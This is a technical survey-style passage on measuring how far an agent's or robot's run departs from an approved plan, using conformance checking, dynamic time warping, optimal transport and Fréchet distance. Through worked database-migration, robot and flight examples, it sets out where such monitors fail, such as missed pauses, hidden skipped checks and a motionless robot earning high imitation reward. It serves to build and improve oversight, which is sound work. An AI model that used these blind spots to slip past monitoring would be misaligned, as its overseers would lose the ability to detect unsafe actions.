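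In *Monitoring Colorectal Cancer Screening at Scale*, a study from northern Portugal, Monteiro, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used precision to look for drift in a log of 6.96 million events. They used a program to build a net from 320,330 screening episodes that began in 2022 and 2023, then compared it with 135,213 episodes from 2024 and 2025. Fitness stayed close to 1.00. Precision for the later episodes was 0.45 with this net and 0.65 with a net built from the later episodes themselves, so they concluded that behaviour had drifted.

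The drop may exaggerate the change, because the earlier episodes had a precision of only 0.53 on their own net. Precision can also be low because people used fewer of the permitted routes or because the log covers too short a period, so a low value is not evidence that anyone broke a rule. In Vienna, precision was between 63% and 75% for the individual cancer stages, partly because the guideline covered ten years and the log only seven and a half.

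The Portuguese study also shows the risk of learning the approved plan from past records. Only about 60% of people with a positive test who entered primary-care follow-up had a colonoscopy within a year, while European guidelines call for more than 90%. In a net built from what usually happens, this shortfall counts as normal. Monteiro and colleagues therefore also compared the episodes with a net based on the guidelines.

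An agent's owner can use precision to check the plan rather than a single run. Before she approves a net, she can also test it on runs she would want to stop, such as D B C M V R, and tighten it if it allows any of them.

### Equally cheap explanations

As with edit distance, the total doesn't show which step was out of place. In the alignment for B M C D V R, D was the extra step, but in another alignment with the same total, the extra step is V. One run can have many alignments, and *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes that the number may be infinite.

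The choice between two tied alignments doesn't affect the distance, but it matters when an institution adds up deviations by step. If the software always makes the same choice, a monthly report could show hundreds of late verifications and no early deletions. A monitor can avoid this by reporting all the tied alignments, or at least by flagging ties.

The explanation with the lowest penalty can also be wrong. If C is missing from the log, the agent may have skipped the check, or the logging system may have lost the entry, and both carry a penalty of 1. *A ground truth approach for assessing process mining techniques* tests alignment methods on artificial delivery logs with known recording errors and known departures, so researchers can compare each computed explanation with the real one. In a real run, the owner would need a second record, such as the backup tool's own log, to tell which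 explanation is right.

### Conformance checking on language models

When the agent is a language model, its text must first be turned into steps. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all the recorded conversations, write a shared list of activities and label each turn with one of them. Replies that differ only in wording get the same label. If the labelling model also gives "I have checked the backup" and "I will check the backup" the same label, alignment cannot recover the difference.

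Lee and colleagues used alignment to train models on mathematics. A language model labelled each step of a solution with one of 20 activities, such as "apply theorem" or "check validity". They then built a process model from the student model's solution, aligned it with a solution from a stronger teacher model, and combined fitness and precision into a reward. With the training method GSPO, this raised the average score of a small Qwen model on five benchmarks from 17.2 to 30.7. (The paper gives 32.5, but that is the average over all seven benchmarks in its table.) More than half of the gain came from one benchmark. With another training method, PPO, the average fell from 22.3 to 20.8. The reward also doesn't depend on what each step contains, so a solution could apply the wrong theorem at the right point without lowering its reward.

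*Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares the handoffs between agents that process payments with an expected sequence. In the migration, the original plan has five transitions between steps: BC, CM, MV, VD and DR. Run 2 contains only the last three, or 60%. Skipping one step breaks two transitions, which makes omissions stand out, but the method compares the run with only one expected order. Elkoussy and Perez also build on conformance checking, using rules about tool calls.

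### Learning the permitted orders from past runs

Writing a net by hand takes a lot of work, and many agent systems use a simpler form, the *partial order*. It specifies which steps must come before others and leaves the order otherwise free. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system for analysing electricity grids, represents a workflow as a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing the prerequisites. Two calls with the same parent and no path between them can run in either order.

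Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, infer such orders from successful runs. In their main example, an agent sets up a server in the cloud. It first creates a private network, then a switch and a security group in either order. It must create the security group before setting the group's permissions, and it must start the server last. This allows three valid sequences, but each log shows only one.

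Their method assumes that an agent usually picks its next step from those whose prerequisites are complete, and that it favours steps that unlock many others. A small probability of error allows for noisy logs. The program then estimates the probability of each "before" relation. For practical use, Li and colleagues keep every relation with a probability of at least one third. The threshold is low because an unnecessary constraint only slows the work, whereas a missing one can make the agent start a step too soon and crash. In a monitor, an unnecessary constraint would cause false alarms, and a missing one would let a violation go undetected.

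The logs need to include runs with different orders to show which steps must come first. If every agent creates the switch first, the order alone doesn't show whether the switch had to come first. A run can also succeed in an order the owner wouldn't allow. Suppose that half of the past migrations deleted the old copy before verifying the new one, and that all of them happened to work. The inferred order would probably allow V and D in either order, although the owner wants V first in case the migration fails. She can use an inferred order as a draft, but she should add the safety checks herself.

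### Runs that are still in progress

For a live monitor, the alignment can stop at the end of the prefix, with no penalty for the steps remaining in the net. *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration* aligns incomplete hospital stays this way to help predict which patients will get worse. Later steps can't reduce the departure already measured.

Prefix costs can still reveal a departure too late. In run 2, the prefix B M has a cost of 0 because the agent could still check the backup later. The cost rises to 1 at V, before the deletion. But if the owner had allowed C at any time before the report, the agent could have deleted the old copy with the backup unchecked, and the prefix cost would still have been 0. The plan therefore has to place any check that protects an irreversible step before that step.

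In *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning*, Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues (2026) calculate how to continue a partial run while breaking the fewest rules or those with the lowest penalties. They combine a Petri net with conditions on data and time. In their hip-fracture example, surgery must take place within 36 hours of the assessment if the patient's temperature is no higher than 37 degrees. Similar conditions would close the gaps in runs 5 and 6 by requiring that D's target be the database that B backed up and that D happen on the evening of the migration.

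### The difficulty of finding the best alignment

Schwanen and van der Aalst worked out how hard it is to find an optimal alignment for different kinds of net. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. NP-complete problems can't be solved this way unless P equals NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. The table also covers the simpler question of whether a run can reach a given arrangement of tokens.

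| Kind of plan | Reaching a given arrangement | Optimal alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound workflow net with at most one token per place | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Sound free-choice workflow net | in P | NP-complete |
| Process tree | in P | NP-complete |
| Process tree in which each step name occurs once | in P | in P |
| Net with a fixed maximum number of tokens | in P | in P |

In a *sound* net, a run can always finish without leaving tokens behind, and every step is possible in some run. In a *free-choice* net, steps that compete for a token share all their input places. A *process tree* represents a plan as nested sequences, choices, loops and parallel branches. Even deciding whether a run fits the plan perfectly is NP-complete for process trees in general.

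These results concern the worst case, and a plan as small as the migration is easy to align. Much of the difficulty comes from parallel branches that share step names. If an agent migrated twenty databases at once and the log contained only tool names, the monitor would have to match each V to a database, and the number of possible combinations would grow very quickly. If every label included the database's name, each step name would occur only once in the plan, which would put the problem in P. These labels would also reveal the error in run 5, where D deletes the wrong database.

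## Dynamic time warping on robot movements

A robot arm's record consists of sensor readings of its position, taken many times a second, rather than named steps such as B or V. Two good performances of the same movement almost never match reading for reading, because one may start faster or pause before the gripper closes. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) stretches the two records until similar positions line up, then adds up the differences that remain.

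Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition. Taras Vintsyuk published it in 1968, and Hiroaki Sakoe and Seibi Chiba gave it its best-known form in 1978. A speaker can hold a vowel for twice as long without changing the word, so a program that compares recordings moment by moment will often treat two recordings of the same word as different words.

### The warping path

Let c(i, j) be the difference between reading i of the demonstration and reading j of the run. The program fills in a table much like the one for edit distance:

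W(i, j) = c(i, j) + min { W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) },

where W(0, 0) is 0 and every other value on the border is infinite. The distance is the number in the last corner. Tracing back from there gives the *warping path*, which lists the paired readings. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) sets out three conditions for this path. It starts with the two first readings and ends with the two last, it never goes back in time, and it never skips a reading. One reading may pair with several in the other record, and each pair costs only as much as its two readings differ.

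Suppose a robot fills a cup with hot water. Once a second, a sensor records how far the arm is from its resting place, and a reading of 2 means the cup is under the tap. The demonstration gives 0 1 2 2 1 0. In a later run, the arm stays under the tap for longer, giving 0 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 1 0. The extra 2s all pair with a 2 in the demonstration, so the DTW distance is 0, even though the cup has overflowed. Pauses and changes of speed don't increase the DTW distance unless time is part of the representation or a narrow window limits the stretching.

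### Repeats and delays in the migration

DTW also works on tool names, with a distance of 0 between equal steps and 1 between different ones. The last column of the table adds an invented penalty of 0.1 for each stretch, where the path advances in one record but not the other. Amerced dynamic time warping, a variant of DTW, uses this kind of penalty.

| Run | Levenshtein | DTW | DTW with stretch penalty |
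|---|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2: skips the backup check | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3: deletes before verifying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4: exports data | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5: deletes the wrong database | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6: deletes two days late | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DTW pairs both verifications in run 1 with the single V in the plan. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows this harmless repeat and stops runs 2, 3 and 4, which no threshold on the plain Levenshtein distance can do. But DTW treats every immediate repeat this way, harmful or not, and it also ignores missing repeats. If a plan requires two approvals in a row and the log uses the same name for both, a run with only one approval has a distance of 0.

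The delay in run 6 doesn't show up because the record contains no times. Recording the agent's latest step once an hour wouldn't help, because the two-day wait would appear as a long row of Vs, and DTW would pair them all with the plan's V without adding to the distance.

### Why DTW is not a metric

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can violate the triangle inequality. An example is the sequences (0), (0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), when each pair of matched numbers adds their difference to the distance. The distance from (0) to (0, 1) is 1. The distance from (0, 1) to (1, 1, 1) is also 1, because the 0 pairs with one of the 1s and the rest match. But the distance from (0) to (1, 1, 1) is 3, because the 0 has to pair with all three 1s, and this is more than the sum of the other two distances. DTW can also give a distance of 0 between different sequences, such as (0, 1) and (0, 0, 1).

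A monitor therefore can't add up the DTW distances between successive runs to get an upper limit on how far the latest run is from the demonstration. A related measure, time warp edit distance, penalizes stretching and is a metric.

### Limiting the stretch

Speech researchers found early on that too much freedom in pairing readings makes different words look alike. The usual remedy is the Sakoe–Chiba band, which allows readings i and j to pair only if |i − j| ≤ w. The band also saves time, because the program fills in only a strip of the table.

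In the cup example, the demonstration has 6 readings and the run has 10. The path has to end by pairing reading 6 with reading 10, so a window of 2 permits no path, and the monitor can treat this as an alarm. Some programs instead automatically widen the window to the difference in length. A long pause then makes the window wide enough to permit a path, so an owner who cares about pauses should turn this feature off or limit the length of the run separately.

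A window limits how far ahead or behind the run is in total, not how long any one pause lasts. If the arm starts two seconds late, it uses up a window of 2, and another one-second delay exceeds the limit. But an arm that waits two seconds under the tap and then hurries back can stay within the same window.

The owner can also add the time of each reading to the record. If each second of difference between two paired readings adds 0.1 to the score, the overfilled cup scores 1.8 instead of 0. This weight sets how many seconds of delay count as much as one unit of distance. Somebody has to choose it for each task, because a ten-second delay may not matter while an arm is carrying an empty cup but does matter while it is pouring.

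*Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) uses DTW at an earlier stage, to build the reference. People guide a robot through a task several times at different speeds, and DTW places their demonstrations on a common time grid. The method then learns a "tube", the region where the robot should be at each moment. Warping removes accidental differences in timing between the demonstrations, but the finished reference still depends on time, so a robot that stopped for long enough would end up outside a moving tube.

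### Soft warping

Training a robot with DTW has a difficulty of its own. The minimum in the recurrence makes the distance change abruptly in slope when a different path becomes the best one, and training methods need smooth slopes to follow. *Soft-DTW* replaces the minimum with

softmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −γ log(e^(−x₁/γ) + … + e^(−xₙ/γ)),

which takes every path into account but gives the cheapest ones the most weight. The smaller γ is, the closer the result comes to ordinary DTW.

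*SURE* (2026) is a method for training robots from demonstrations. It uses soft-DTW to avoid penalizing a robot for approaching an object slowly and then closing the gripper quickly when the demonstrator moved at an even pace. The comparison leaves out the gripper, so closing it too early wouldn't change this part of the training score.

Soft-DTW doesn't generally give identical records a score of 0, which is a drawback for a monitor. For example, two copies of the sequence (0, 0) have three warping paths, each with a total difference of 0, so with γ = 1 their soft distance is −log 3, or about −1.1. A monitor therefore has to compare a run's score with the scores of known good runs.

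### Catching a robot's mistakes

In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tested soft-DTW as one of several ways to detect a robot's errors. Their own dataset has two tasks. In one, a robot sets a table in front of four cameras. In the other, an arm sorts waste on a moving conveyor belt under one camera. They recorded 100 correct demonstrations of each task and tested the detectors on 21 table-setting runs and 51 sorting runs, some of which contained errors such as dropped, misplaced or missed objects.

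A vision-language model finds the objects in the first image, and tracking software follows each object's centre, which turns a run into a set of paths. The soft-DTW detector compares each object's path with the demonstrations and keeps the smallest distance. Half of the demonstrations serve as references, and the other half set the threshold. Rolland and colleagues also used four tasks from BotFails, an earlier public benchmark. The table gives average rates per time step. It includes their own method, TPC, which measures how far each object strays from the demonstrated paths and whether the objects' movements correlate as they should.

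| Detector and dataset | Failed time steps detected | Normal time steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-DTW, new dataset | 20.0% | 6.9% |
| TPC, new dataset | 75.2% | 9.3% |
| Soft-DTW, BotFails | 34.5% | 13.0% |
| TPC, BotFails | 79.9% | 12.2% |

These false-alarm rates are less reassuring than they look because they are averages over lenient settings, at which up to about 80 to 95% of faultless runs could trigger an alarm at some point. An operator who stopped the robot at every alarm might interrupt most of its good runs.

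On the new dataset, soft-DTW detected 30.0% of the failed time steps in waste sorting but only 9.9% in table setting. Rolland and colleagues attribute this to soft-DTW comparing each object separately. The demonstrators didn't always put the cup in exactly the same spot, so a cup in the wrong place relative to the plate can still follow a path that looks normal on its own.

Comparing each object's path separately also hides the order of events. Suppose a robot should put down the plate and then the cup, but puts down the cup first. Each object still moves once, and only the time it spends still before and after the move has changed. Because DTW ignores those differences in timing, both paths have a distance of 0 from the demonstration. To detect the swap, a monitor has to put the positions of all objects into one record and warp them together. The record then contains a moment when the cup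 is on the table and the plate isn't, which never occurs in the demonstration.

It isn't always necessary to warp all the variables together. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021) used DTW to compare normal and faulty gestures by surgical robots, and found no significant difference between warping each variable separately and warping them as a group. This is presumably because the parts of an instrument move together within one short gesture. The study also compared normal gestures with each other, which shows how much distance to expect when nothing has gone wrong. An owner could set a threshold the same way, by comparing normal runs.

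Soft-DTW may have done poorly in Rolland and colleagues' test partly because of how they turned distance into an error score. They used the absolute difference between the run's smallest distance to any demonstration and the average distance between demonstrations. A good run usually resembles at least one demonstration closely, so its smallest distance is below the average, and taking the absolute value turns this closeness into a high score. Before they set thresholds, soft-DTW scored failed time steps lower than normal ones more often than not. The scoring method can't fully explain the result, because another path comparison without the absolute value also did worse than chance on waste sorting. But a version of Fréchet distance, which uses the largest gap along the path instead of the sum, detected 70.1% of failed time steps on the new dataset and wrongly flagged 8.2% of normal ones.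 The recorded paths therefore contained much more evidence of failure than this soft-DTW detector found.

### Matching without regard to order

Another way to compare movements is *optimal transport*, which treats each reading in the run as a small heap of sand and each reading in the demonstration as a hole to fill. It finds the way to fill the holes with the least total effort, where moving sand takes more effort the further apart the two positions are. If both records have the same length, this amounts to finding the one-to-one pairing that takes the least total effort.

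*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers use optimal transport to train agents, describes the basic version as treating a trajectory as a "bag of states". This version ignores when each state occurred, so it can pair the start of a run with the end of the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration lifts a cup from the table to a shelf, at heights 0, 1, 2 and 3, while the run lowers it, at heights 3, 2, 1 and 0. Optimal transport pairs equal heights and gives a distance of 0. DTW has to pair the states in order and gives a distance of 8.

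Zhu and colleagues describe a method called TemporalOT that makes two corrections. It applies a mask that prevents readings too far apart in time from being paired, much like the Sakoe–Chiba band, and it compares short stretches of the records instead of single readings. With a mask that allows pairs at most one place apart, the reversed cup movement has an average gap of 1.5 per reading instead of 0.

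The migration shows why a mask alone may not be enough. Plain optimal transport gives run 3 a cost of 0 because it contains the same six steps as the plan. It also gives 0 to D B C M V R, which deletes the database before backing it up. With a mask of one place, at least three of the six pairs in D B C M V R are mismatches, but run 3 still has a cost of 0 because V and D have each moved by only one place. Comparing stretches of two steps raises run 3's average cost to 0.25, since no stretch of the run exactly matches "verify, then delete".

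### Closeness and order on 32 benchmarks

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) tested how much these choices matter when a program learns by imitation. The program earns reward only for staying close to an expert's trajectory, not for completing the task, so it learns the wrong behaviour if closeness is measured poorly.

Dong and colleagues varied the measure of closeness and the temporal constraint separately. They measured closeness by optimal transport or by distance to the nearest expert state, and each measure had a version that ignored order and one that respected it. TemporalOT was the ordered version of optimal transport. For the ordered version of the nearest-state measure, they cut the expert's trajectory into consecutive segments and compared each moment of the run only with the corresponding segment.

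The program learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded runs, on 23 of the benchmarks. It learned online, by practising, on the other nine, which are all robot manipulation tasks. The offline column shows the total of the normalised scores achieved with a learning algorithm called IQL, and the online column shows the average success rate.

| Measure of closeness | Respects order | Offline total | Online success |
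|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | no | 1,184 | 43.5% |
| Optimal transport (TemporalOT) | yes | 1,218 | 50.0% |
| Nearest expert state | no | 1,212 | 0% |
| Nearest state in the matching segment | yes | 1,226 | 45.9% |

Offline, the choice of rule made little difference, and all four totals were close to the 1,247 that the same algorithm reached with the tasks' real rewards. With a stronger algorithm, tuned separately for each rule, the differences on the nine walking and running datasets almost disappeared. Order mattered more as the number of expert demonstrations grew from 1 to 20. Both rules that ignored order got worse, probably because a state was more likely to resemble a moment in one of the demonstrations by chance.

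Online, the nearest-state rule that ignores order failed on every task. A robot that never leaves its starting position stays close to the expert's first state, so it can collect a high reward. A monitor that used this rule would give that robot an almost perfect score.

Dong and colleagues conclude that online learning makes little or no progress without a temporal constraint. Their figures support this for the nearest-state rule but not for optimal transport, which reached 43.5% without one. This is probably because optimal transport must match every expert state with some part of the run, so standing still leaves most of the demonstration poorly matched. For a monitor, it may therefore be as important that the measure covers the whole plan as that it accounts for order. DTW does both, since its path must pass through every reading of both records in sequence.

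The evidence is indirect because a success rate measures how well a reward trains the learner, not how well a distance detects errors. The two ordered rules also depend on the learner moving at about the expert's speed. Matching by segment would count a long pause as a departure, whereas DTW without a window would not.

### Warping a run in progress

Ordinary DTW must pair the last reading of the run with the last reading of the demonstration, which makes no sense while the robot is still moving. *Open-ended* DTW lets the last reading of the run pair with any reading of the demonstration. After j readings of the run, the distance is the smallest W(i, j) over all i. As with edit distance, this is the distance to the nearest prefix of the demonstration. This distance never falls as new readings arrive.

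Optimal transport doesn't have this property. If a monitor compares run 3 with a plan prefix of the same length, the cost rises when the agent deletes the old copy and returns to 0 when it verifies the new one. An operator who looked only at the latest score would see nothing wrong, although the agent had deleted the old copy before verifying the new one.

The best-fitting prefix also gives an estimate of the robot's progress, which helps detect pauses. While the cup is overflowing, the open-ended distance stays at 0, but the matched position remains at the tap. The monitor can raise an alarm if this position doesn't advance within a set time. A robot that stops halfway has still followed a prefix of the demonstration perfectly, so the monitor also needs to detect when the run has ended. It should then switch back to ordinary DTW, which counts the missing half.

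Gordić and Jovanović (2019), in *Collision Detection on Industrial Robots in Repetitive Tasks*, match part of one signal with the most similar section of the other. Their system records one cycle of a repetitive job and compares later measurements with it while the robot works. One rule flags large differences between matched readings, and a more sensitive rule is meant to detect weaker collisions. They tested the system on two industrial robots without adding external sensors.

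Letting the match start and end anywhere works well for collisions, where the monitor only has to detect whether the signal looks wrong at this moment, but less well for an approved plan. If the match can start anywhere, M V D R fits the last four steps of the migration plan exactly, and the distance is 0 even though the agent never made a backup. A monitor for a plan should therefore fix the start of the match and leave only the end open.

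## Fréchet distance on vehicle and aircraft routes

Dynamic time warping adds up every gap between a run and its plan. For a lorry or an aircraft, the largest gap is often what matters, because the vehicle has to stay within a corridor around its approved route. *Fréchet distance* stretches the two records as warping does, but keeps only the largest difference between paired positions. It is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and Helmut Alt and Michael Godau introduced it to computational geometry in 1991.

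### The dog and the leash

Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog walking along another, with a leash between them. Each may slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them get from the start of their path to the end. If P is the approved route and Q is the recorded track, it is

d<sub>F</sub>(P, Q) = min<sub>ρ,σ</sub> max<sub>t</sub> |P(ρ(t)) − Q(σ(t))|,

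where t goes from 0 to 1, and ρ(t) and σ(t) are how far along their paths the person and the dog are at moment t. Both functions are continuous and never decrease. For each way of walking, the maximum is the longest that the leash has to be. The minimum then picks the way of walking that needs the shortest leash.

A tracker records separate readings, so many programs use the *discrete* Fréchet distance. Bringmann (2014), in *Why walking the dog takes time*, replaces the person and the dog with two frogs, which at each step either jump to the next point on their path or stay where they are. With c(i, j) as the distance between point i of the route and reading j of the track, the recurrence in Chan and Hair's *Shaving Two Logs for Discrete and Continuous Fréchet Distance* (2026) is

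F(i, j) = max { c(i, j), min { F(i−1, j), F(i, j−1), F(i−1, j−1) } },

where F(1, 1) is c(1, 1) and every value outside the table is infinite. This is the warping recurrence with one change: the program takes the larger of two numbers where warping adds them.

The discrete distance is never smaller than the continuous one, and it can be much larger if the points are far apart. An aircraft halfway between two waypoints 200 km apart is 100 km from both, so the discrete distance is at least 100 km even if the aircraft never leaves the route. Adding more points along the route reduces the error, which is at most the largest gap between neighbouring points.

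Both versions of the Fréchet distance satisfy the triangle inequality, which dynamic time warping doesn't. An operator can therefore thin out a long track before comparing it and know the maximum error this introduces. If the simplified track is within a Fréchet distance of 0.05 km of the full one, the result is off by at most 0.05 km.

### Direction and order

A simpler measure is the *Hausdorff distance*, the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. It doesn't depend on the order in which the vehicle visits those points. Suppose a van's planned route runs from kilometre 0 to kilometre 3 of a straight road, but the van drives to kilometre 2, turns back to kilometre 1 and then continues to kilometre 3. Both paths cover the same stretch of road, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.

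The Fréchet distance is 0.5 km. The person on the planned path can't turn back, so the best strategy is to wait at kilometre 1.5 while the van goes on to 2, returns to 1 and comes back to 1.5, which keeps the two within half a kilometre of each other. In general, turning back along a straight road adds half the length of the backtrack to the Fréchet distance, so a corridor of 1 km still allows a vehicle to go back over 2 km of its route.

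The Hausdorff and Fréchet distances differ more when the vehicle drives the whole route in the wrong direction. If a security patrol is supposed to drive clockwise round a circular road but drives anticlockwise, the Hausdorff distance is still 0, while the Fréchet distance equals the diameter of the circle.

Some monitors check only whether each reading lies near some part of the route, which computes just one half of the Hausdorff distance, from the track to the route. A lorry that never leaves the depot passes this check, just as a motionless robot could collect a high reward in Dong and colleagues' experiments with the nearest-state rule. The other half, from the route to the track, would show that the lorry missed nearly all of the route.

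### The free-space diagram

To compute the continuous distance, Alt and Godau first solved the simpler problem of deciding whether the distance is at most some number r. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Constant Approximation of Fréchet Distance in Near-Linear Time*, explain the method with a *free-space diagram*, a rectangle with the position along the route on one axis and the position along the track on the other. A point is free if its two positions are at most r apart. The Fréchet distance is at most r exactly when a path can go from the bottom left to the top right corner through free points only, without moving left or down.

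With r = 0.4, the van's first stop at kilometre 2 is free only for route positions between 1.6 and 2.4, and its return to kilometre 1 is free only for positions between 0.6 and 1.4. A line through both ranges would have to move backwards along the route, so the answer is no. With r = 0.5, the ranges meet at 1.5, so a line can pass through both without moving backwards.

Each pair of straight segments forms one cell of the diagram. The free part of a cell is convex, so a program needs only a fixed number of operations to find which points on the cell's top and right sides the line can reach from its bottom and left sides. Checking every cell this way takes time proportional to the number of cells. Finding the exact distance requires a search for the smallest r that works, which adds a logarithmic factor to the running time in Alt and Godau's method. If the approved corridor already fixes r,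 the monitor can skip the search.

The diagram can also be used while the vehicle is still travelling. After each new reading, the program keeps the route positions that the line can reach. If none are left, the distance will exceed r however the journey continues, so the monitor can raise an alarm.

### Corridors

An aircraft's filed route is mostly a list of waypoints, and a navigation standard sets how closely the aircraft must follow the line between them. Under the RNP 1 standard, an aircraft must stay within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of the centre line for at least 95% of the flying time.

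A smaller example shows how the choice of measure changes the verdict. Suppose a route runs straight for 10 km and its corridor extends 1 km to each side. The route has 11 points, 1 km apart, and each aircraft's track has one reading per point. One aircraft flies 0.9 km to the left of the line all the way. Another flies exactly on the line except for one reading, which is 1.1 km to the side.

| Flight | Discrete Fréchet distance | DTW distance |
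|---|---|---|
| 0.9 km off the line throughout | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| One excursion of 1.1 km | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a threshold of 1 km, Fréchet distance flags only the excursion. DTW adds 0.9 eleven times for a total of 9.9, so any threshold between 1.1 and 9.9 flags only the steady offset. If the corridor keeps aircraft away from a military zone, the excursion is the worse departure. But if the aircraft is photographing a strip of land below the line, the steady offset may spoil the whole survey, while the excursion spoils one picture. The DTW figure also depends on how often the tracker reports. With 21 points and 21 readings over the same 10 km, the steady offset's DTW distance would rise to 18.9, while its Fréchet distance would stay at 0.9.

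Unlike both measures, the 95% rule in RNP 1 limits the share of time an aircraft spends outside the corridor. On a two-hour flight, an aircraft could spend six minutes outside, at any distance, and still meet the rule. An operator who wanted to limit both time and distance could apply the percentage to the ordinary corridor and set a wider maximum with Fréchet distance.

Air traffic controllers also change routes during flight, for example to give a pilot a shortcut or avoid a storm. The approved plan is then the latest clearance, and a monitor that still compared the aircraft with the filed route would raise an alarm at every shortcut.

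### What the maximum leaves out

Speed, waiting and arrival time don't affect the Fréchet distance, because the person and the dog may walk at any pace. A security van that stops on its route for three hours has a distance of 0 from its planned route, and so does one that arrives three hours early. As with the robot under the tap, a timer on the matched position detects the stop. A list of times at which the van should pass certain points also detects early arrival.

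Adding time to the record works here, as it does for warping. If one minute counts as much as 1 km, arriving 30 minutes late gives a distance of at least 30. Altitude has to be scaled separately. Controllers usually keep aircraft on busy routes either 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. In plain kilometres, a height error of 1,000 feet adds at most 0.3 to the distance, although it can be as serious as a sideways error of 9 km. Multiplying heights by 30 makes the two errors count about equally.

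A lasting offset inside the corridor adds no more to the Fréchet distance than a brief one of the same size. An aircraft that stays 0.9 km to the left of its route has the same Fréchet distance as one that is 0.9 km off for a single reading. Reporting the average offset as well would distinguish the two cases.

The number of departures doesn't affect the Fréchet distance either. Once a vehicle has been 8 km off its route, any later departure of up to 8 km leaves the distance unchanged. If an operator excuses a long detour by raising the threshold for the whole journey, other departures of that size will also pass. It's safer to add the detour to the plan, or to compute a separate distance for each stage of the journey.

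### One bad reading

A single faulty reading can determine the Fréchet distance. Suppose that, for one reading, a satellite receiver wrongly places the steadily offset aircraft 40 km from the line. The Fréchet distance becomes 40 km, which doesn't show that the aircraft was otherwise inside the corridor. DTW also rises, from 9.9 to 49, but the other ten readings still contribute to the total.

A monitor can reject readings that imply an impossible speed. If a lorry's tracker reports once a minute, a jump of 40 km would mean the lorry was travelling at 2,400 km/h. The monitor could also wait for two readings in a row outside the corridor before raising an alarm, but it would then miss a real excursion that lasts only one reading. The right choice depends on how brief a serious error can be. A robot can drop a cup in a fraction of a second, which may partly explain why a Fréchet detector did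 so much better than soft-DTW in Rolland and colleagues' tests.

Missing readings can make the Fréchet distance too small. The continuous version joins the last reading before a gap to the first one after it with a straight line, so a detour during the gap does not increase the distance if both readings are on the same straight part of the route. The monitor therefore has to report long gaps separately.

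### The six migrations

If the distance between two tool names is again 0 when they are the same and 1 when they differ, the discrete Fréchet distances of the six migration runs are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Runs 1, 5 and 6 get 0 for the same reasons as with DTW.

With these values, Fréchet distance can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 exactly when the run and the plan are identical after consecutive repeats of a step are reduced to one. *Fine-Grained Hardness of Approximating Dynamic Time Warping* (Wang, 2026) gives the same condition for dynamic time warping (DTW). A run that skips one check gets the same Fréchet distance of 1 as a run with six exports in a row, whereas DTW counts the mismatches.

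The owner could give more serious mismatches a larger value, but the steps can still be paired in a way that avoids them. Suppose a mismatch between D and any other step counts as 10 and every other mismatch counts as 1. In run 3, which deletes the old copy before verifying the new one, the two Ds can pair with each other. The plan's V then pairs with the run's M, and the run's V pairs with the plan's R. The largest mismatch is 1, so the early deletion has the same distance as a skipped backup check. A rule that D may never come before V is more reliable here than any choice of values.

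### Running time

For all three alignment measures, the standard program fills in a table with one entry for each pair of positions, so comparing two records of n steps takes about n² operations. Comparing an agent's run of 1,000 tool calls with a plan of the same length requires a million entries, which a computer can fill in well under a second. Comparing a ten-hour flight, recorded once per second, with a route of 40 straight segments requires 1.44 million. The program is slow when both records are long. If each has a million readings, the table has a trillion entries and takes about a quarter of an hour to fill at a billion entries per second. Comparing every pair of runs in a large archive is also slow.

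Researchers have reduced the quadratic time only slightly. Chan and Hair found the fastest known exact algorithms for Fréchet distance in October 2026. For the discrete version, the time is proportional to n² (log log n)² / (log n)², which for a million points is about 21 times less than n², before counting the extra work per operation. The table shows what is known about each measure when both records have n steps, where ε is any fixed positive number.

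| Measure | Standard method | Fastest known exact method | Known approximations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | n² | about n²/(log n)² | within a factor of 1 + ε in near-linear time, if every edit has weight 1 |
| Dynamic time warping | n² | n² log log log n / log log n | mostly for special kinds of record |
| Fréchet distance | n² (discrete), n² log n (continuous) | about n²/(log n)² | within a factor of 3 + ε in about n<sup>5/3</sup> |

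### The lower bounds of 2014 and 2015

In 2014, Bringmann gave a reason for this lack of progress by linking Fréchet distance to *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for N variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y or z", that must all be true. Trying every choice takes about 2<sup>N</sup> steps. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is the conjecture that no method is much faster once the clauses are long enough.

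Bringmann splits the N variables into two halves, each with 2<sup>N/2</sup> possible assignments of true and false. He turns each assignment into a short piece of curve and joins the pieces for each half into one long curve. He designs the pieces so that the two long curves have a Fréchet distance of at most 1 exactly when some assignment from the first half and some assignment from the second together satisfy the formula. Each curve has about n = 2<sup>N/2</sup> points, so an algorithm that computed their distance in time n<sup>2−δ</sup>, for some δ above 0, would solve satisfiability in about 2<sup>(1−δ/2)N</sup> steps, which the hypothesis rules out.

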